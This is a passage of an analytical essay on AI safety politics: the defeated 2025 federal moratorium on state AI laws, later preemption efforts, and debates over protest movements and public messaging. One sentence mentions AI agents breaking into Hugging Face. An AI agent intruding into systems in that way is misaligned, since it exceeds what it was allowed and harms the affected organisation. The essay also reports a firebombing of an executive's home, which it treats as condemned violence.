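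The advocates got a binding law a year after SB 1047, but it did not require outside audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, about nine months before six companies signed a voluntary promise at the White House to hire outside auditors.

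## The campaign to stop states from regulating AI

California enacted SB 53 three months after Congress came close to penalizing states for enforcing such laws. In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). This time the industry wanted a new law and its opponents only had to preserve the status quo, which the research on lobbying suggests is easier.

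### A ban inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium on state AI regulation in 2024. Its supporters argued that companies could not keep up with fifty sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a national set. The House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending bill.

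The House text barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. It exempted a few kinds of law, such as those with criminal penalties. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined five kinds of existing state law that the ban might void, including consumer protection, children's online safety and transparency rules for developers. No state yet had a major law on frontier models, so a ban on such laws alone would have upset few people. Because the moratorium covered nearly everything, it threatened laws that many other groups had worked for.

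The campaign to stop states from regulating AI did well while few people noticed it. Taxes and spending drew far more attention than the proposed moratorium on state regulation, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, and Representative Luz Rivas's attempt to remove the moratorium from the bill failed in the House Rules Committee. Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports that the House then passed the whole bill by 215 to 214. On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

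### The broadband condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd rule, senators can object to provisions in such a bill that affect the budget only incidentally. A plain ban on state laws would have been vulnerable to that objection, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money.

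Cruz first wanted to shut states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, but later limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved the rewritten version (Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025)). Opponents disputed whether the broadband fund was safe. Arnold and Bullock (2025) of LawAI, a legal research group, identified the text's effect on existing broadband money as one of the unresolved problems in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*.

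The answer mattered a great deal to the states. Split evenly, $500 million would give each state $10 million, which California could easily have given up to keep enforcing its laws, while $42 billion would give each state $840 million, which few governors would have turned down.

Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) judged that the broadband condition backfired. It got the moratorium past the Byrd rule, but it also turned a dispute about AI into one about rural internet connections, which gave even governors with no view on AI a reason to care.

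### What the opponents wanted

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents, though other reports give 37 attorneys general. The governors wanted to keep their states' powers, but their letter, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, endorsed both the budget bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected on more practical grounds, telling Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Texas had just passed an AI law protecting children and that its legislature would not meet again for two years.

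Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted to save state rules on social media and chatbots, and Nashville's music industry wanted to save the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* also collects objections from a dockworkers' union worried about automation, a group concerned with self-driving cars, a church ministry and the Writers Guild of America East.

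Many activists on the right distrusted the technology companies because they believed social media platforms had suppressed conservative speech during the COVID-19 pandemic. Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former adviser to Trump, said he opposed a completely unregulated AI industry run by a handful of men. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" and accused the companies of wanting to steal copyrights, harm children and silence conservatives.

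Safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, needed states to be able to regulate AI because Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk. Almost none of the coalition's other members had joined for that reason.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, cared most about children and musicians, and she wanted Cruz's committee to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. This made her both the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic and someone Cruz could bargain with.

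### The compromise and its collapse

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal on a five-year moratorium. States could still enforce laws on matters such as children's online safety and artists' voices, as long as the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That proviso threatened to cancel the exemptions. A law about AI-generated voices burdens AI by design, so a company could have challenged almost any such law. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published an analysis concluding that the amendment seemingly failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made a similar argument. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disagreed, saying the text named a few more kinds of law that the moratorium would not touch.

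*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, reconstructs the following day. Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday and asked for an hour of his show, because he thought the compromise was worse than the original. Davis said that 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. If that figure is right and every message went to a Republican, the 53 Republican senators received an average of about 170 each. That is enough to keep an office busy for a day, though 3,000 people is a small crowd compared with the antinuclear rallies.

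Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and offered his audience's support if she abandoned the deal. She did so at about 8 p.m., saying the deal could allow the companies to keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to delete the moratorium. Her office later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

### Why 99 votes do not mean 99 opponents

The moratorium was already in the bill, so its opponents needed a majority to remove it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were likely to vote for removal. Blackburn and two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, brought the total to 50, but an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine then added the 51st vote.

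From that point, a vote for the moratorium was unlikely to save it and could only annoy voters and governors. A public appeal from Trump might still have changed the result. Nguyen reports a rumor that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but he never did. Davis says he had urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. At about 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted with the majority.

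Removing the moratorium required only four of the 52 Republican votes for removal, so the other 48 are weak evidence of what those senators thought of preemption. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal, but he was voting against all amendments on principle, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, so his vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium. On the Senate floor, Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Republican lobbyists had also expected to win that morning.

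The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, similarly attributed the defeat to how Cruz had drafted the proposal to fit the rules of reconciliation. It did not think nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws.

### What the safety groups contributed

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives safety groups a lot of credit. It says that advocates picked up LawAI's analysis on Monday and sent it to Senate leaders, and that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others. The next day, she explained her decision by citing "problems with the language," which resembles the lawyers' objection more than Bannon's.

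However, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, another safety group, told The Verge that events had basically gone the way Davis and Bannon described. His account carries some weight because he was crediting others. Thierer told AP that Republican hostility to the technology companies had made the difference (*How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban on state AI laws*, 2025).

The AI safety groups seem to have supplied legal work and organization to a coalition whose political strength came from others. The governors, the child-safety groups and Bannon's audience would have opposed the moratorium even if the AI safety groups had stayed out. Another lawyer would probably have found the flaw in the compromise, but perhaps not within the 30 hours between LawAI's analysis and the vote. Since the opponents had no votes to spare until late on Monday, even a modest contribution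 could have been decisive.

Transformer suggested that a moratorium covering only rules against extreme risks, like those in SB 1047, would probably have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports this, since she accepted the deal when she thought it preserved protections for children and artists. Later attempts to preempt state laws came closer to testing the idea.

### The attempts after July 2025

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to preempt state AI laws. That attempt also failed. It was the second time the industry's allies had failed to attach preemption to unrelated legislation, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*.

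Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to broadband money for purposes other than building networks. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace much of what SB 53 requires.

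The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would spare certain state laws, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The order did not list laws on catastrophic risk among the exemptions.

The White House published that proposal on March 20, 2026. It would let states enforce general laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and let local authorities decide where data centers are built. But under the proposal, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), Neil Chilson, a Republican former official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the proposal as an attempt to "build a larger tent." House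 leaders hoped to pass preemption in a package of children's online safety bills. The industry's allies had lost to a coalition that included child-safety groups, and were now trying to recruit some of its members.

| Proposal | State laws it would have spared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws with criminal penalties and a few others | Passed the House, but the Senate removed it |
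| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Also children's safety and artists' likenesses, unless the burden on AI was "undue" | Blackburn withdrew |
| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws on children, fraud and consumers; data center siting; the states' own use of AI | No law by December 2026 |

These versions increasingly spared the laws that mattered to the safety groups' allies, but still targeted rules on how companies develop models. The allies have left, but preemption has still not passed. Transformer's bet could still be right, because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, whereas the 2025 moratorium needed only a simple majority.

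Federal agencies were slow to carry out the executive order. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but in May National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the Commerce Department's evaluation and the two commissions' work had stalled. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

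### Colorado's retreat

Colorado had already replaced its act by then. The original law, passed in 2024, tried to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, and Trump's order had singled it out as a law that could force models to give false answers. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." (A June report, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*, said there was no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law, which is hard to square with the Colorado suit.)

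The campaign against state laws may therefore have weakened Colorado's law without Congress passing anything. But Colorado might have rewritten the law even without the lawsuits. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and AP reports that legislators elsewhere were also abandoning broad rules on bias because governors found them too onerous. The original law was mainly about discrimination, so the change set back civil rights and privacy groups more than it did people worried about catastrophic risk.

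### Blocking a law and passing one

"It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said after the moratorium's defeat (AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*). A dockworker and a country singer could both oppose the moratorium without knowing each other's reasons, but to pass a law together, they would have to agree on which companies it covers and what those companies must do.

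Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70 senators want some federal AI law, and a bill has three disputed clauses: which models it covers, who audits them, and whether state laws survive. If each clause loses 10 percent of the remaining supporters, about 51 senators (70 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) support the whole bill, nine short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The 41 senators who can block the bill don't need to share a reason for opposing it. Senators often vote for bills with clauses they dislike, so bargaining can recover some of the lost support, usually by making the bill vaguer or giving something away.

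In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it paired a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with safety duties for the largest developers. Licensed auditors would check the companies every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft was much more technically precise than anything the 2025 coalition had needed to write. Leading members of both parties soon attacked it. By November Trahan was rewriting a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state laws would survive.

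The disagreements continued in December, when a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and the head of EPIC met on a panel. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about preemption. The legislator worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, while the lobbyist wanted to settle first what an audit would measure. None of them was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

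State legislatures are a partial exception to the claim that broad coalitions are better at blocking legislation than passing it. By June 2026 Illinois legislators had voted almost unanimously to require large developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the technology trade group CCIA had asked for a veto (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). State bills do not need 60 votes in the US Senate, and their drafters can copy definitions that other states have already settled.

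Like its opponents, the industry has had trouble getting legislation through Congress. Supporters of preemption have to define which state rules count as regulating AI "development," and each definition gives some senator a reason to object. Until a preemption law passes, the states keep their powers. The July 2025 vote against the moratorium was therefore a practical as well as a symbolic victory for safety advocates, because California might otherwise have had to give up federal money to enforce SB 53.

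## Street protest and the dispute over building a mass movement

The groups that hold street protests about AI risk had little to do with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that the contribution of PauseAI, the best known of these groups, "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. He thought this was lucky, because if safety groups had organized the calls to senators, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the callers as part of a funded campaign. Other advocates think the AI safety cause needs its own supporters, since Bannon's audience may not help next time.

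### The protests

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and it now has separate American and British organizations. It wants governments to pause the training of the most powerful models, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and practices civil disobedience. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

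A third group, Stop the AI Race, grew out of a hunger strike in September 2025, when Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he said that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressing a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying." He mainly asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to support a conditional pause. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to one.

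On March 21, 2026, Trazzi's group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Stop the AI Race (2026) asked each chief executive to promise to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking. This condition addresses the common objection that a company that pauses alone only hands its lead to a competitor.

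It also makes the promise easy to make. Suppose there are five major labs, each with an independent 80 percent chance of making the promise. The chance that all five make it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent, and one refusal leaves the other four free to carry on. A chief executive who expects a rival to refuse can therefore sign without expecting to stop anything. Trazzi's group would still gain something from the signature, because the executive could no longer say that he opposes a pause in principle.

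Estimates of the crowd varied. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of people outside Anthropic, while Stop the AI Race's event page recorded 189. In a post reproduced in exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026), Trazzi claimed nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the marchers were mostly men and nearly all white. Even by Trazzi's count, there were about a seventh as many marchers as people arrested at Seabrook in 1977.

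Events over the next six months should have helped recruitment. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning about human extinction, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Five days after the essay, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). That number understates the group's support, because it called the rally at short notice and held it on a Thursday morning. But a march in the same city on Saturday, November 14 drew only about 150 people, according to an AFP report in La Nación (*Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*).

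The November protest took place in some 20 cities, with about 100 people in Paris. British crowds have been somewhat larger. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February and that hundreds joined a later PauseAI march there. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said her group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting."

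The marches have produced few results. Amodei's essay came close to what the March protesters had asked for, but the attack on Hugging Face and his own staff's worries explain it better than a march six months earlier. Trazzi has also complained that chief executives commit to nothing when they say what they "expect" to happen. PauseAI's most visible success was a letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians in August 2025, complaining that Google had broken a promise about safety testing.

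### Why Leicht thinks a movement would drift

Leicht's first argument against building a movement is that its demands can be hard to change. People join because of vague ideas and specific demands, he wrote, and they measure success by the demands. Changing a demand can therefore feel like betrayal, and discussing a change may split the group.

Useful AI policy, however, has to keep changing. Leicht gives two examples of demands that he thought would have left a movement stuck with something unworkable by 2025: a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and rules for models trained with around 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The right policy also depends on how good Chinese models are and how developers divide computing power between training models and running them, and both keep changing.

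A road safety campaign can use death counts to justify moving from seat belts to car design to speed limits, without seeming to have changed sides. The leaders of an AI safety movement would have no agreed measure to justify a new demand, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Leicht thinks some apparent victories might even be harmful, such as a company keeping its most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them.

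Safety groups' modest demands in 2025, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, would not draw a crowd either. A movement would therefore have to appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. Leicht expected these causes to take over the movement, especially as the 2028 election approached, because their stories are clearer to voters and it is more obvious what to do about them.

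He added that politicians take up a movement's proposals in the hope that its members will reward them. If the members want "AI regulation" in general, politicians can earn that reward with almost any law that mentions AI, and they have no reason to choose one that reduces catastrophic risk.

The record of Stop the AI Race is some evidence against the first part of this argument. The group first sought voluntary promises from one executive, then from three, and in November it began calling for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities). It does not seem to have split over these changes. But it is tiny and its founder still leads it, so it could change course more easily than a movement with local branches.

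A narrow demand can also attract people who would avoid a broad one. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would not have joined a July march against AI in general, and that he went because he admired the conditional pause as a demand. But the demand is more precise as a slogan than it would be in practice, because auditors would still need to know what counts as developing a frontier model, and the answer would depend on the technical details that Leicht says keep changing.

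### The case for outside pressure

Elmore argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that outsiders complement insiders. Insiders who want another meeting have a reason to ask for less than they think necessary, a pressure that protesters don't face. Felix de Simone, a PauseAI US organizer who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative.

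The change of president in 2025 supports Elmore on one point. It ended safety advocates' access to the White House, but it would not have ended their support in congressional districts if they had built any.

Alex McCoy is responsible for alliances on the left at Humans First, a political advocacy group. He replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organized constituencies will shape what it passes. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so he wants them to ally with people who already have a grievance and will fight hard over it. He describes jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms of an underlying problem, which is a few investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

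The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly proposes concentrated power as the common ground and recommends that advocates look for allies in unions, churches and town halls. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the general public, told Transformer that safety advocates should take "side roads" through people's other worries about AI, because those who refuse are "not getting anywhere."

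McCoy makes a strong case about who will take part, but doesn't answer Leicht's question about what they will ask for. A nurse and a safety researcher may both think that AI executives have too much power, but a law that taxed the executives or broke up their companies would satisfy that complaint without requiring anyone to test AI models.

Leicht's alternative is closer to McCoy's than the tone of the dispute suggests. He would like a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organization with work on legislation against sexual images of children. He argues that a narrow group is harder for other causes to capture, and that if the group makes a mistake, the public will not blame AI safety as a whole.

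The main disagreement is over whether these groups should present themselves as one movement. Leicht also fears that opponents will call a movement astroturf, meaning a paid campaign that pretends to be spontaneous. He points out that politicians treat a few thousand activists as a sign of what many more voters think. If 5,000 people call Congress, and a senator assumes that one in 200 people who share their view will call, she infers that a million people hold it. If she learns that paid organizers found the callers, and guesses that one in ten sympathizers called, she infers only 50,000.

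That is a good reason for caution about paid organizing, but it applies to narrow groups too, as OpenAI's subpoena to Encode showed. An opponent who discovers that a safety donor funds an artists' group might publicize that more than the same donor's funding of PauseAI, which never hid its purpose.

### Telling lawmakers about extinction

Leicht also worried that a movement would discredit the experts. Few people outside the field can tell one safety organization from another, so a reckless protester could embarrass researchers who had nothing to do with him. Similarly, many advocates in government have avoided the subject of extinction because they expect it to sound like science fiction.

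ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly in Britain, asked lawmakers for meetings and told them plainly that superintelligence might cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, wrote in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that policy experts had warned him politicians would not listen. He reported that the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

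About three in four is a high rate, and it is evidence against the fear that politicians will end a meeting when they hear the word "extinction". But the lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a bill that the government opposes. Britain still had no law on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026.

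ControlAI used an alarming message but delivered much of it in private meetings with decision-makers. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that advocates can be frank in such meetings than that they need a mass movement, two claims that the dispute tends to combine.

### What the message experiments measured

Two sets of experiments offer evidence on which message to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favors strict rules for AI but ranks the issue low when asked to compare it with others. The paper recommends talking about harms close to people's lives to raise the issue's salience.

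*AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a summary of research that tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilize them and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers also used survey data from five countries to identify two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", that seemed especially receptive and more likely to take part in civic action.

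The result fits other polling. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, according to Transformer. But a message test records how people react to a text, and does not show whether they would come to a meeting six months later or what kind of law they would support. A parent who joins out of concern about chatbots might welcome rules on testing AI models for biological weapons risks, or might lose interest once a chatbot bill passes.

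Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about immediate problems such as bias, and others about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but their concern about immediate harms stayed roughly as high as before. In all three experiments, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

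This undermines a common objection to AI safety campaigns, which Deborah Raji raised in 2023, at least with regard to public opinion. Raji was talking about lawmakers, though, whose time is limited. A committee can spend its year on one AI bill and neglect another even if voters care about both.

The study also tests the effect in only one direction. Leicht fears that jobs and data centers will crowd out concern about extinction, and McCoy's strategy depends on that not happening. To test this, researchers would have to recruit people with a message about jobs, measure how much they care about rules for the most dangerous models, and observe what they do when a coalition has to drop part of its program.

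Advocates who want to use both messages still have to decide which to put first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for leading with something else. It cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed as a result. Support this broad suggests that advocates' main difficulty is getting people to act on an opinion they already hold.

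### The October walkout

On October 20, 2026, a coalition tried McCoy's approach on a national scale, with a walkout in about 50 cities and colleges to demand a freeze on AI development. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights groups had started in August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union, Stop the AI Race, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists.

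The coalition's organizers still warned of extinction. Their page prominently quotes employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who think AI might kill everyone, then adds concerns about stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, about two dozen people held signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers," according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

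Elsewhere, local organizers focused on the harms closest to them. In Denver, they demanded a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers (Denver7, *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). Students in Tallahassee focused on surveillance (WTXL, *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*). In Boston, the head of the teachers' union summarized its demands as "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News, *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). None of these short reports mentions extinction or loss of control, though the local news crews may have preferred to cover other topics.

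Safety advocates had noticed the same mixture at their own protests. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who described one protest's participants as "about half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups." Alexander thought this mixture was basically unavoidable.

The walkout supports both sides of the dispute. McCoy can point out that a coalition reached about 50 places seven months after safety advocates alone had filled a few city blocks, and that it introduced the idea of extinction risk to nurses and climate activists who might not otherwise have read about it. Leicht can point out that a legislator in Denver would have learned from the crowd that it disliked data centers, but not how to test a model. A freeze is also a simple demand that everyone can share for different reasons, much like the demand to defeat the moratorium. The coalition has not yet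 agreed on the conditions for ending it.

### Salience and precise law

Leicht extended his argument in *Seductive Salience* (2026). He claims that once an AI issue becomes important to voters, policy on it depends less on AI than on the general political mood. He expects people to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason. He also expects politicians to attach AI to whatever they already campaign on, as he thinks Senator Bernie Sanders did when he added a pause in AI development to his long fight against corporate power. Such blame and campaigning have little to do with whether a particular rule would work.

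Leicht argues that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution after AI has destroyed jobs, need public attention because no group of insiders could pass them quietly. For others, including frontier safety, he thinks a law that is only roughly right may be worse than none. He fears that heavy-handed rules would push companies to use their best models only internally, or would fix in law some technical detail that soon stops mattering. He argues that intense public attention works well for blocking a proposal, and his main example is the campaign against the moratorium.

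California's experience partly supports his view. The more precise parts of SB 53 came out of a much calmer process than the fight over SB 1047, though the state might not have begun that process without the fight.

Leicht describes raising salience as a way of increasing volatility. Whether an advocate should want that depends on the odds and payoffs, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a quiet campaign has a 40 percent chance of producing a modest law, which an advocate values at 3 points. Its expected value is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points. A public campaign has a 15 percent chance of producing a strong law worth 10 points, a 35 percent chance of producing a clumsy law that does 2 points of harm, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is (0.15 × 10) − (0.35 × 2), or 0.8 points, so this advocate should choose the quiet campaign.

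The public campaign becomes the better choice if companies take advantage of low public attention to block the modest law and its chance of passing falls below about 27 percent. It is also better for an advocate who thinks extinction is likely and that a modest law would hardly help. If she values that law at only 1 point, the quiet campaign is worth 0.4 points. People can therefore accept all of Leicht's reasoning about volatility and still disagree with his advice. Leicht concedes that it is rational for advocates to draw more public attention to the issue if the industry refuses every compromise, and he urges companies to settle early to avoid worse rules later.

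Companies will follow that advice and compromise in private only if they expect the public to be angry and organized later, and somebody has to do the organizing. Leicht could answer that AI will become a major political issue whatever advocates do, so companies will expect public pressure anyway. But the small protest crowds of 2026 suggest that people worried about AI don't organize very quickly on their own, and a company might reasonably decide to wait.

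Leicht suggests that technical experts on both sides use their political money to persuade politicians to talk about other subjects for a while. He admits that the democratic objection to keeping an issue quiet troubles him, but he answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that the public can then judge their record. He would give them until at least the 2028 presidential election.

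Voters can judge a record only if they can see it, and the White House has kept its test for AI models classified. If Culpepper is right that business tends to get its way when the public pays little attention, a quieter debate also favors AI companies over their critics. And if safety advocates are right about the danger, some of the harm might come before voters have a chance to respond.

These objections don't refute Leicht's strongest point, that someone has to write the definitions and a crowd can't. But even a carefully written draft is vulnerable, as Obernolte and Trahan found with their House bill. Advocates who have good definitions but no supporters can do little if someone powerful objects.

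### The attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that the man had written online about the danger of extinction from AI. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, then released them pending investigation. Neither had any reported connection to the first suspect.

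The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." The previous November, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a person described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements against violence then.

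Safety organizations already took the risk of association seriously. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI development down.

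Some people on social media applauded the attack on Altman's home. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced a wave of attacks on oil executives. That is plausible, but the suspect had already found an organization that preached nonviolence, and if the police allegations are true, its forum did not stop him.

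A movement's radical flank is its most confrontational part, and researchers have studied whether it helps or harms the moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). People who read about a radical group in the animal rights or climate movement became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderate group seemed reasonable by comparison. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda.

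This is awkward for PauseAI, which combines a radical agenda with lawful tactics. The experiments suggest that demanding a pause would not by itself make an audit law look moderate, though this is a common argument for the demand.

Evidence from real protests points in a similar direction. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in November 2022 (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental group. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the study, told Transformer about a similar case. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking roads and said it had failed, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate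 groups then won policy changes.

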